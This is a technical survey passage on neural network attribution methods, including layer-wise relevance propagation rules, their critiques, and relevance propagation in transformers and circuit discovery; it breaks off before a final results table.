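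Böhle and colleagues concluded that a model can be interpretable and still perform well, and the ImageNet results largely support this for image classifiers of moderate strength. Gao and colleagues, however, found a definite trade-off between capability and interpretability. Increasing model size improved both, but keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remained difficult, and the researchers think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

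For this reason they also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two to match at every layer, with "bridges" that translate activations from one model to the other, so that researchers could study the sparse model in place of the dense one. The results are preliminary. This approach leaves the dense model unchanged, whereas B-cos conversion replaces it. But, as with Anthropic's transcoders, the readable substitute may not work the same way as the original.

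## How layer-wise relevance propagation explains a prediction

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does not change the trained network. It needs one forward pass and one specially designed backward pass, so a graphics processor can produce hundreds of heatmaps per second. But the user has to choose a rule for the backward pass, and two reasonable rules can disagree about which input mattered most.

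### The backward rules

The backward pass starts from the score of one class. Let $a_i$ be the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ its weight to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ the relevance that $j$ has already received. Unit $i$ contributed $a_i w_{ij}$ to the sum that $j$ computed, so it receives the same proportion of $j$'s relevance:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{k} a_{k} w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

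This rule, called the 0-rule, divides each $R_j$ into shares that add up to 1, so relevance is conserved, except that a unit's bias may absorb some of it. An input whose contribution has the opposite sign to the total gets a negative share.

Conservation alone rules out very little. Bach and colleagues defined the method as a set of constraints that many formulas can satisfy, and they gave an example of a bad one. If each input's share depended only on the size of its contribution and not on its sign, the scores would still add up correctly, but every input would count in favour of a positive prediction. If the prediction were "cat", for example, no part of the picture could count as evidence against it.

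The 0-rule can assign very large positive and negative relevance when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 100 and −99 to a unit, they receive 100 times and −99 times the unit's relevance. The epsilon rule limits this by adding a small number $\varepsilon$ to the denominator, with the same sign as the denominator. The added term absorbs some relevance, so conservation holds only approximately.

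The gamma rule, which Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019) described in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, favours positive contributions instead:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^{+})}{\sum_{k} a_{k} (w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^{+})}\, R_j$$

Here $w^{+}$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. With $\gamma = 1$, positive weights count double. As $\gamma$ grows, negative contributions matter less, and in the limit the result is the positive-only rule. That rule is also the special case $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ of the older alpha-beta rule, which shares out relevance separately among positive contributions (multiplied by $\alpha$) and negative ones (multiplied by $\beta$), with $\alpha - \beta = 1$.

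### A small network worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad f = 2h_1 - h_2$$

For the input (2, 1), the hidden units are 3 and 1, and the output is 5.

The 0-rule gives $h_1$ a relevance of 6 and $h_2$ a relevance of −1, which are their contributions to the output. Of the 3 in $h_1$, $x_1$ supplied 2 and $x_2$ supplied 1, so they receive 4 and 2 of its relevance. They contributed 2 and −1 to $h_2$, so they receive −2 and 1 from it. The totals are 2 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives the same result, since the gradients are 1 and 3.

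Under the gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$, the contributions to the output count as 12 and −1, so $h_1$ receives 12/11 of the output's relevance of 5 and $h_2$ receives −1/11. The relevance of $h_1$ still divides in the ratio 2 to 1, because both of its weights are positive. For $h_2$, the contributions count as 4 and −1, so the shares are 4/3 and −1/3. The inputs receive total relevances of about 3.03 and 1.97.

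| Rule | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum over inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-rule | 6 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 5 | −0.83 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 5.45 | −0.45 | 3.03 | 1.97 | 5 |
| Positive-only | 5 | 0 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 5 |

The 0-rule ranks $x_2$ first and the gamma rule ranks $x_1$ first, though both conserve relevance exactly. Deleting inputs doesn't show which ranking is right, because setting either input to zero lowers the output from 5 to 2.

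The network's behaviour near this input doesn't support the gamma rule's ranking either. Around (2, 1) the network computes $x_1 + 3x_2$. In a simpler network that computed this sum directly, all three conserving rules would assign the inputs scores of 2 and 3. The gamma rule therefore gives different explanations for two networks that respond identically to small changes around this input. A defender could argue that an explanation should differ when the networks compute the result differently, but the rule would then need some justification beyond a correct total.

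### The link to Taylor expansion

The Berlin group's theoretical justification comes from Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point $\tilde{x}$:

$$f(x) \approx f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_i (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde{x})$$

If $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$, the terms of the sum are contributions that add up to roughly $f(x)$. This works badly when applied to a whole deep network. The nearest point with an output of zero may look identical to the original image, and more distant ones may not resemble natural images. The gradients of deep networks are also very noisy.

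Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands each unit separately. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, explains how this leads to the different propagation rules. The paper approximates a unit's relevance as its activation times a constant. An active ReLU unit is linear, so the expansion has no error, and the only remaining choice is the reference point.

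For $h_2$ in the small network, the 0-rule corresponds to the reference point (0, 0) and gives contributions of 2 and −1. The gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$ corresponds to (2/3, 2/3), where the unit is just switching off, and gives contributions of 4/3 and −1/3. Samek and colleagues prefer the gamma rule in many layers because its reference point is closer to the input and so brings in fewer irrelevant factors.

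This makes the rules less arbitrary, but it doesn't prove that any of them is correct. Treating part of the relevance as a constant is an approximation, which Samek and colleagues support with an informal argument. The rules also depend on a preference for nearby reference points.

### Choosing rules in practice

Most users combine several rules. Samek and colleagues recommend the 0-rule only for the very top of an image network, the epsilon rule for the fully connected layers near the output, and the gamma or alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers below, where the positive and negative effects of single pixels are hard to identify. The pixels need another rule because their values may be negative. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses a similar combination for tissue images, with the epsilon rule in the classification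 layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. For a convolutional network that classified text, however, the epsilon rule worked well.

Recurrent networks required a new rule because the gates in an LSTM multiply a signal by a number between 0 and 1. The Berlin group's rule assigns all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, as if the gate were an ordinary weight. It clearly outperformed two alternatives, one that divided the relevance equally and one that divided it in proportion to the two values. Later rules for attention in transformers use much the same idea.

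Samek and colleagues compared LRP with other methods on a model that is 93.3% accurate at answering questions about pictures of simple objects. For questions about whether two objects had the same shape, LRP ranked "shape" among the three most relevant words 5,534 times, while deleting words one at a time ranked it there 3,001 times. Gradient times input most often put "object", "the" and "thing" in the top three. These results favour LRP if the model relies on the words a person would expect, but the experiment did not establish that it does.

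Samek and colleagues also suggest searching for the best combination of rules when there is an objective test of explanation quality. This is sensible, but once the test has been used to choose the rules, a good score on it is no longer independent evidence that the heatmaps are faithful.

### Spurious cues

The method's best-known discovery came from photographs of horses. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of system that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both had been trained on the 20 categories of the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, and they recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier. But the network's heatmaps highlighted the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted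 the bottom left corner, where many of the pictures had a copyright tag.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) reported that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Removing it greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but hardly affected the network's. Adding a tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language.

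The comparison also explained other differences in performance. The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats largely by the water below them, and sheep by their wool. The network used the outline of the sheep and did much better, at 74.04% against 49.58%. The researchers used the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 100$ for the Fisher vector heatmaps, because it performed best when they disturbed the highlighted regions and measured the drop in the score. The researchers, who had invented the method, noted that this violated conservation, but they accepted inexact totals to get better heatmaps.

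Neural networks also relied on spurious cues, but finding them took more than looking at individual images. Lapuschkin and colleagues computed heatmaps for all the images in a class, used a clustering algorithm to group similar ones, and inspected the groups. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse class, there were groups for a horse with its rider, for hurdles and other riding equipment, and for tags in portrait or landscape images. For the neural network's aeroplane class, the heatmaps in one group highlighted the image borders. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others, and the padding on aeroplane images was mostly plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had not noticed this when they previously looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes.

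They also studied a network that played a pinball video game better than people do. Its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. The network had learned to nudge the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. On a real machine, such nudging would soon end the game.

The heatmaps were most useful here for suggesting where to look. In the horse and aeroplane cases, the convincing evidence came from editing the images afterwards. The tag and the padding were also easy to spot because nobody expected a classifier to use those parts of the image. If a network recognised horses only by the colour of their coats, its heatmap would highlight the horse and look reasonable.

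### Concept relevance propagation

Concept relevance propagation tries to show what the network responded to in the highlighted region, as well as where the region is. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) at Fraunhofer HHI presented it in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. The backward pass runs as usual down to a chosen layer. There the researcher keeps the relevance of one unit or channel, sets the rest to zero, and continues the pass to the pixels. This gives each unit or channel its own heatmap.

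In the small network, the 0-rule's result of (2, 3) is the sum of (4, 2) through $h_1$ and (−2, 1) through $h_2$. Only the separate scores show that $x_2$ raises the output in two ways, by increasing $h_1$ and by reducing $h_2$, a unit that counts against the output.

To find out what a unit represents, Achtibat and colleagues collect the images in which it receives the most relevance. The circuits researchers at OpenAI had used the images that activated a unit most strongly, but a unit may be very active in an image and hardly affect the classification. Choosing examples by relevance shows how the network uses the unit. Polysemantic neurons are still a problem, because this method can't make a unit respond to only one thing.

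Dreyer and colleagues at the same institute extended this work in 2025 with SemanticLens. It passes each unit's example images through a separate model that relates images to text, so researchers can search a network's units using a written description or look for units that have no plausible role in the task. By then the Berlin researchers were asking much the same questions about internal units as the circuits researchers, and they were using relevance to score a network's components as well as the pixels of its input.

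### Randomisation tests and the Berlin reply

A heatmap can look convincing even when it has little to do with what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this at Google Brain, and their paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), contributed to a wider distrust of saliency maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained networks on shuffled labels and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

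The maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients at the last convolutional layer, changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same maps after randomisation. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

Adebayo and colleagues did not include LRP in their main experiments. They noted only that the epsilon rule is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks without biases. The equivalence is exact for the 0-rule and approximate for a small $\varepsilon$. Gradient times input had a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had lost their learned weights, but the rank correlation between the original and new scores fell to zero almost immediately when the comparison included their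 signs.

Other researchers questioned how general these results were. Yona and Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), built tasks from images with more than one object, so that they knew which object should matter. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks as well as the plain gradient did. Kokhlikyan and colleagues, in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that every method that leaves the gradient unmodified was sensitive to randomisation.

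The Berlin group responded in detail a year later. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, first criticised the way the tests measure change. A common measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$ is the structural similarity index, which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is very low and they pass with an excellent score. The test therefore rewards noisy methods, and the gradients of deep networks are noisy.

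Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should not change completely when the upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers stay intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't make the lake relevant. Strong activations also tend to stay important under random weights. If one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, then by their formula the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a unit with random weights. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer may hardly alter the output, so the explanation shouldn't change much either.

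Binder and colleagues then ran a different test on three networks and 1,000 images. They blurred the 30 patches that each map ranked highest and measured how far the prediction fell. Several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and a related method called integrated gradients.

Guided backpropagation beat them too, even though it had failed the randomisation test most clearly. Binder and colleagues see this as a reason not to rank methods by randomisation. It could also mean that the blurring test is too easy. Most photographs in the dataset have one main object, so any map that outlines it will do well, whether or not the map explains the choice of class. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurred images are unnatural and that different ways of altering an image give different results.

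Their argument against using the tests to rank methods is convincing, since a method can improve its score just by adding noise. They still accept randomisation as a yes-or-no test of whether an explanation depends on the learned weights at all. Nothing in their argument justifies a method whose maps stay the same even when the output changes completely.

### Rules that lose information about later layers

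Some LRP rules come close to that kind of failure. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested LRP directly and proved why the positive-only rule has this problem. Their paper, one of the most serious challenges to the method, came from the Freie Universität Berlin, in the city where LRP was developed.

The small network shows how the information gets lost. Under the positive-only rule, $h_1$ always passes two thirds of its relevance to $x_1$ and one third to $x_2$, while $h_2$ passes all of its relevance to $x_1$. However the layers above divide the relevance between $h_1$ and $h_2$, $x_1$ receives between two thirds and all of it. Each further layer mixes positive shares again, which narrows the range of possible results.

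In a deep network, the backward pass multiplies the starting relevance $v$ by a long product of matrices with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, such a product approaches a matrix of rank 1, which has the form $c\,g^{\top}$. The result is then

$$c\,g^{\top} v = (g^{\top} v)\, c$$

The starting relevance affects only the number $g^{\top} v$, which scales the heatmap's fixed pattern $c$. Choosing another class therefore changes at most the heatmap's overall strength or sign.

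In practice, the positive-only heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical on a picture with a cat and a dog. Gu, Yang and Tresp had reported this lack of class discrimination in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) and proposed subtracting a heatmap for the other classes. Sixt and colleagues replied that subtraction makes the remaining differences more visible but doesn't stop the loss of information.

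To measure the loss, they sent two random sets of relevance scores backward from a late layer and checked whether these ended up pointing in the same direction. The rules differed considerably:

| Rule | Does the proof apply? | Measured loss of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0-rule | No | None of this kind |
| Positive-only | Yes | Almost complete, even in a six-layer network |
| Alpha-beta with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | No, because some shares are negative | Still severe |
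| Alpha-beta with $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 4$ | No, for the same reason | Weaker in VGG-16, considerable in ResNet-50 |
| 0-rule in the top dense layers, alpha-beta below | Only to a positive-only part | Reduced in VGG-16, not resolved in ResNet-50 |
| Gamma | No, because some shares may be negative | Not measured |

With the combined rules on VGG-16, the upper layers could strengthen or weaken whole regions of the map but could not change which details stood out within them. A small $\varepsilon$ should behave much like the 0-rule. The gamma rule is harder to judge. It keeps some negative contributions, but it approaches the positive-only rule as $\gamma$ grows, so a large $\gamma$ in many layers probably causes the same loss. In one experiment, Binder and colleagues used $\gamma$ values that fell from 1 to 0.01 across the convolutional layers, but they did not repeat the measurement of Sixt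 and colleagues.

The 0-rule avoids the problem but is noisy in deep networks, which is why the Berlin group developed the other rules. More stable rules seem to be less sensitive to the class. Samek and colleagues concede that the positive-only rule is not selective enough on typical image classifiers, but still suggest it as a first choice for an unfamiliar ReLU network because it has no settings to adjust. That is poor advice for anyone who wants to know why the network chose one class over another. The rule may be adequate for images with only one kind of evidence. Sixt and colleagues' example is brain scans from patients with Alzheimer's disease, where local signs of damage are enough and there is no competing object to confuse with them.

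### Impossibility results for attribution

A more general criticism concerns what attribution scores can reveal. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) studied methods whose scores are complete and linear. Complete scores account for the whole difference between the output and a baseline. Scores are linear if those for a sum of two models equal the sum of the models' separate scores. They proved that, for sufficiently flexible classes of models, such methods can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether a model relies on a spurious feature. The scores describe one input, and models with the same scores for that input may behave quite differently on others.

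The theorems cover methods such as integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on game theory. Among the LRP rules, the 0-rule comes closest to meeting the conditions, because it is linear and, without biases, conserves the output exactly. The gamma rule is not linear. In the small network with $\gamma = 1$, it gives scores of (2, 1) for $h_1$ alone and (1.33, −0.33) for $h_2$ alone. If it were linear, its scores for the whole output would be twice the first pair minus the second, or (2.67, 2.33), but they are (3.03, 1.97). The theorem therefore doesn't cover the gamma rule directly, but the rule's scores also describe a single input and guarantee nothing about others.

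Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model, then testing it by running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs. Many users seem to lack such a test. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation methods. Feature attribution was the most popular kind, used by 70.6%, but 44.1% of all respondents said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

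## Relevance propagation in transformers and in circuit discovery

In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying each input by its gradient gives scores that add up to the output. In a transformer they generally don't, because of its smoother activation functions, normalisation and attention. In 2022, researchers in Tel Aviv and Berlin proposed fixing this by treating some of the quantities inside the network as constants. Anthropic's attribution graphs rely on the same step, and since 2025 researchers have used it to find circuits with less computation.

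### Where gradients go wrong

Many language models use an activation function called SiLU, which multiplies a number by a gate between 0 and 1:

$$\text{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

At $x = 2$ the gate is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The gradient is 1.09, because a larger $x$ also opens the gate further, so gradient times input is 2.18, which is more than the whole output. Freezing the gate (treating 0.88 as a constant in the backward pass) brings the score back to 1.76.

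Normalisation causes the opposite error. Its simplest version divides a single number by its own size, $x/|x|$, which gives 1 for any positive $x$. A small change in $x$ doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and $x$ gets a score of zero, even though the output depends on nothing else. If we treat the denominator as a constant, $x$ gets a score of 1, equal to the output.

When the input has several numbers, the gradient-times-input scores cancel instead of vanishing. Dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length gives (0.6, 0.8). For the first output, gradient times input assigns the two inputs scores of 0.384 and −0.384, while treating the length as fixed gives 0.6 and 0. These frozen scores add up to the output, but they omit the effect of the 4, which lengthens the vector and so lowers the first output from 1 to 0.6. B-cos explanations likewise miss the influence of the cosine factor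 because they treat it as fixed.

Attention combines both kinds of dependence. Suppose a head reads two tokens with the values 1 and −1, and the query at the current position is 1. The head multiplies the query by each token to get attention scores of 1 and −1. The softmax function turns these scores into proportions by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, which gives 0.88 and 0.12. The output is 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × (−1) = 0.76.

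| Method | First token | Second token | Query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.09 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 1.60 |
| Proportions frozen | 0.88 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.76 |

The plain gradient more than doubles the total and gives the second token a positive score, although the head would output 1 if that token were masked. The frozen version gets the sign and the total right. But it gives the query a score of zero, even though the head would divide its attention equally and output 0 if the query were zero. Much of the later disagreement about relevance in transformers is about this missing query score.

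### The 2022 rules

Ali and colleagues worked out how much relevance each operation adds or loses. For an attention head, the surplus depends on the covariance between the attention scores and the token values. In the example the covariance is 0.42, and it enters twice, which accounts for the extra 0.84. For normalisation, the share of relevance that survives is

$$\frac{\epsilon}{v + \epsilon}$$

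where $v$ is the variance of the numbers being normalised and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.00001$, about a thousandth of one percent gets through.

Their remedy was to freeze the attention proportions and the normalisation denominators. If $p_{ij}$ is the proportion of its attention that position $j$ gives to token $i$, and $\mu$ is the mean of the numbers being normalised, the two operations become

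$$y_j = \sum_i [p_{ij}]_{\text{frozen}}\,x_i, \qquad y_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{[\sqrt{v + \epsilon}\,]_{\text{frozen}}}$$

Both are now linear in $x$, so the ordinary relevance rule for weighted sums applies. Applying it only requires marking the two quantities as constants in the model's code and computing gradient times input as usual, which takes no longer than before.

The researchers tested this on nine datasets of text, molecules and handwritten digits. In one test they began with an empty input, restored the most relevant parts first, and averaged the model's probability for the correct class over the steps. On short film reviews this average was 0.847 with the plain gradient and 0.908 with both rules. Combining the rules beat every other method they tried on all nine datasets.

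Freezing the normalisation denominators alone gave about nine tenths of the total improvement across the datasets. Freezing attention alone helped much less, and on two datasets it was slightly worse than the plain gradient. The evidence was therefore much stronger for the normalisation rule than for the attention rule from the start.

Ali and colleagues also looked for bias in DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify film reviews. They explained the difference between its positive and negative scores and found no consistent gap between male and female names. But "lee", "barry" and "coen" were among the names that pushed most strongly towards a positive verdict, and "chan", "saddam hussein" and "castro" were among those that pushed most strongly towards a negative one. The researchers avoided the more direct test of substituting names in fixed sentences because artificial sentences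 can make a model behave unpredictably.

Before these rules, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) had used relevance to score attention heads in transformers, stopping the backward pass at the heads instead of continuing to the words. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of the 2022 rules had no rule for the activation functions in MLP layers. Later versions use the identity rule, which passes a unit's relevance through the activation function unchanged. For SiLU, this is the same as freezing the gate.

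Many newer models also multiply two activations together inside the MLP. If the activations are 3 and 4, gradient times input gives each the full product of 12, for a total of 24. The half rule gives each 6. For the gates in LSTMs, the Berlin group had found that assigning all the relevance to the signal worked better than splitting it equally, so the best way to divide relevance between two factors seems to depend on what they do.

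### The same step in Anthropic's attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues freeze the same two quantities in their attribution graphs. They note that the linear weight in each edge is a gradient computed with the non-linear parts held constant. An edge is therefore gradient times input on a frozen model, which is also what Ali and colleagues compute. The main differences are in the treatment of the MLP layers and in what receives a score:

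| | Relevance rules, 2022 | Attribution graphs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention proportions | Frozen | Frozen |
| Normalisation denominators | Frozen | Frozen |
| MLP layers | Ordinary gradient through the neurons | Transcoder features, plus error terms |
| Start of the backward pass | The output score | The output tokens and each feature in the graph |
| Result | One score for each part of the input | A network of contributions between features |

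The two groups had different reasons for freezing. Ali and colleagues wanted scores that add up to the output. Anthropic's researchers wanted the direct effect of one feature on another to be linear, so that each edge would have a definite weight. A weighted sum has both properties, so both aims led to the same procedure.

Each group also had its own precedent. Ali and colleagues point to work from 2019 in which Berlin researchers treated LSTM gates as constants. Ameisen and colleagues trace their approach to the framework paper that Elhage and colleagues published at Anthropic on 22 December 2021, about seven months before Ali and colleagues presented their rules at a conference. That paper separated what a head does with the tokens it attends to from why it attends to them. Two groups that built transcoder graphs in 2024 used the same separation. These dates and credits are evidence that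 the two lines of research reached the idea independently.

Ameisen and colleagues mention that researchers could use a model's own MLP neurons in place of the transcoders and keep the rest of the method. This would bring the graphs even closer to relevance propagation and save a lot of computation. They estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take roughly 3,844 hours on an H100 GPU.

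### Should relevance pass through the softmax?

Freezing the attention weights leaves unexplained what produced them. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) agreed that the 2022 rules were a considerable improvement, but objected that stopping the backward pass at the softmax avoids the problem of non-linear operations instead of solving it. Their method, developed at Fraunhofer HHI, propagates relevance through the whole attention module.

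It first splits the relevance of each product equally between the attention proportion and the token value. The half that belongs to the proportions then passes back through the softmax. If $Z_{ji}$ is the attention score and $A_{ji}$ the resulting proportion, the rule is

$$R_{Z_{ji}} = Z_{ji}\left(R_{A_{ji}} - A_{ji}\sum_{i'} R_{A_{ji'}}\right)$$

This comes from a Taylor expansion of the softmax around the actual scores. Finally, the method splits the relevance of each score equally between the query and the token that produced it.

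In the two-token example, the first token receives 0.493, the second −0.007 and the query 0.105. The query now gets some credit, but the second token's negative influence has almost disappeared. The total is 0.591 instead of 0.76 because the constant part of the Taylor expansion absorbs the rest.

Achtibat and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers, and reported that its explanations were more faithful than those of existing methods. The method also let them score neurons inside the model. In one demonstration, they found a neuron behind the output "Arctic", disabled it, and got "Desert" or "Candy Store" by activating other neurons.

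#### The case against

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) raised two objections. One concerns implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function should get the same explanation. Suppose a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, and relevance is split equally between the two factors at each multiplication. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, the inputs 2, 3 and 4 receive relevance scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one input to zero would lower the output by 24 in both cases.

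The researchers then built a small attention network without a softmax, in which the order of the two matrix multiplications makes no difference to the output. They trained it on images of handwritten digits and computed AttnLRP scores for each order. The two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

An explanation of a network should not depend on the order in which software multiplies three matrices, because that order isn't a mechanism the network has learned. This applies to circuit research too, although implementation invariance can seem like the wrong requirement there, since a circuit is a claim about how a network computes its function. The objection to order-dependent explanations has less force for standard transformers, because the softmax sits between the two multiplications and they can't simply be regrouped.

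The other objection is that passing relevance through the softmax makes the scores less accurate. You and colleagues compared both approaches with leave-one-out, which masks one word at a time and measures the change in the output. They also removed words in order of relevance and compared the effect of removing the least relevant first with that of removing the most relevant first. A larger difference means a better ranking. The results for BERT were:

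| Method | Short reviews: correlation with leave-one-out | Short reviews: removal score | Long reviews: correlation with leave-one-out | Long reviews: removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention frozen | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

Freezing agreed much better with leave-one-out on short reviews, but hardly better on long ones. Each method did better once on the removal test. In tests that changed the treatment of one layer at a time, freezing helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be better in early layers.

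They suggest two reasons why the softmax rule might go wrong. When attention is spread evenly by default, relevance also spreads evenly, including to tokens that contribute nothing. When the attention scores are large but similar, removing one token may have a big effect that a local approximation can't predict.

Leave-one-out is a doubtful standard for long texts, however. On the long reviews it ranked words far worse than either relevance method, probably because a long review makes the same point several times, so removing one word changes little. The result also depends on how a word is removed. In the example with two tokens, masking the second token raises the output from 0.76 to 1, but setting its value to zero lowers the output to 0.73, because the head still gives it some attention.

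#### A separate account of attention scores

Anthropic's researchers took another approach in July 2025. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, keep the attention proportions frozen when they compute edges, and explain the attention scores in a separate step. A score depends on the vectors at two positions. If sparse autoencoders rewrite these vectors as sums of features, with activations $a_i$ and directions $u_i$ at the query position and $b_j$ and $v_j$ at the other, then

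$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{terms for biases and reconstruction errors}$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score.

This filled a gap in the earlier graphs, which could not show why Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B when asked what year the Second World War ended. The heads involved responded to features for "correct answer", and more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. To test this, the researchers suppressed the features on option B and added them to the wrong options, which changed the model's answer.

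In another example, Haiku reads about "Aunt Sally" and later completes "Aunt" with "Sally". Features for the names of aunts and uncles helped draw attention back to "Sally". When the researchers removed these features from the scores of the relevant heads, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead. They had to change 3–10% of all heads to get this effect, apparently because later heads compensate for earlier ones. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

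The method explains scores before the softmax, so it doesn't directly explain why one token gets more attention than another. It also requires autoencoders on the residual stream, which makes the edges through MLP layers non-linear again. But it separates what a token contributed from why the model attended to it, while AttnLRP combines the two in one number. One number per word may be enough for a user who wants a heatmap over a prompt, but circuit researchers usually need both pieces of information.

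### From attribution patching to relevance patching

Attribution patching is a cheap estimate of what activation patching would find. Let $n$ be a component's activation and $L$ the quantity of interest, such as the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The estimate is

$$\hat{c}_{\text{AtP}}(n) = \left(n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{original}}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

with the gradient taken on the original prompt, and researchers average it over many pairs of prompts. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every component at once.

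Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, changed one term. They replaced the gradient with the coefficient $\rho$ that relevance propagation uses, where a component's relevance is its activation times $\rho$:

$$\hat{c}_{\text{RelP}}(n) = \left(n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{original}}\right)^{\top} \rho$$

The cost is the same. The work was a collaboration between TU Berlin, Oxford and Neel Nanda, who had proposed attribution patching in 2022.

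A single SiLU unit shows why this can help. Its input is 2 on the original prompt, so the gradient is 1.09 and the relevance coefficient is 0.88:

| New input | True change in output | Attribution patching | Relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.76 | −2.18 | −1.76 |
| −1 | −2.03 | −3.27 | −2.64 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 0.88 |

The gradient is the slope of the curve at the original point, so it works best for small changes. The relevance coefficient is the slope of the straight line from the origin to that point, so it is exact for a change to zero. With normalisation, too, each method is right for some changes and wrong for others. In the one-number version, replacing 2 with −2 changes the output from 1 to −1. Relevance patching correctly predicts this change of −2, while attribution patching predicts no change. But replacing 2 with 3 leaves the output at 1, as attribution patching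 predicts, while relevance patching predicts a change of 0.5.

Neither estimate is therefore better in principle. Their relative accuracy in a real model depends on the sizes and directions of the changes that patching makes, and can only be determined by comparing both estimates with actual patching.

### How well the estimates match real patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues made this comparison on the indirect object task. They built 100 pairs of prompts from three templates and swapped the two people's roles within each pair. For eight models, they computed the true patching effects and both estimates for the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. The correlations with the true effects were as follows, with attribution patching first and relevance patching second in each cell:

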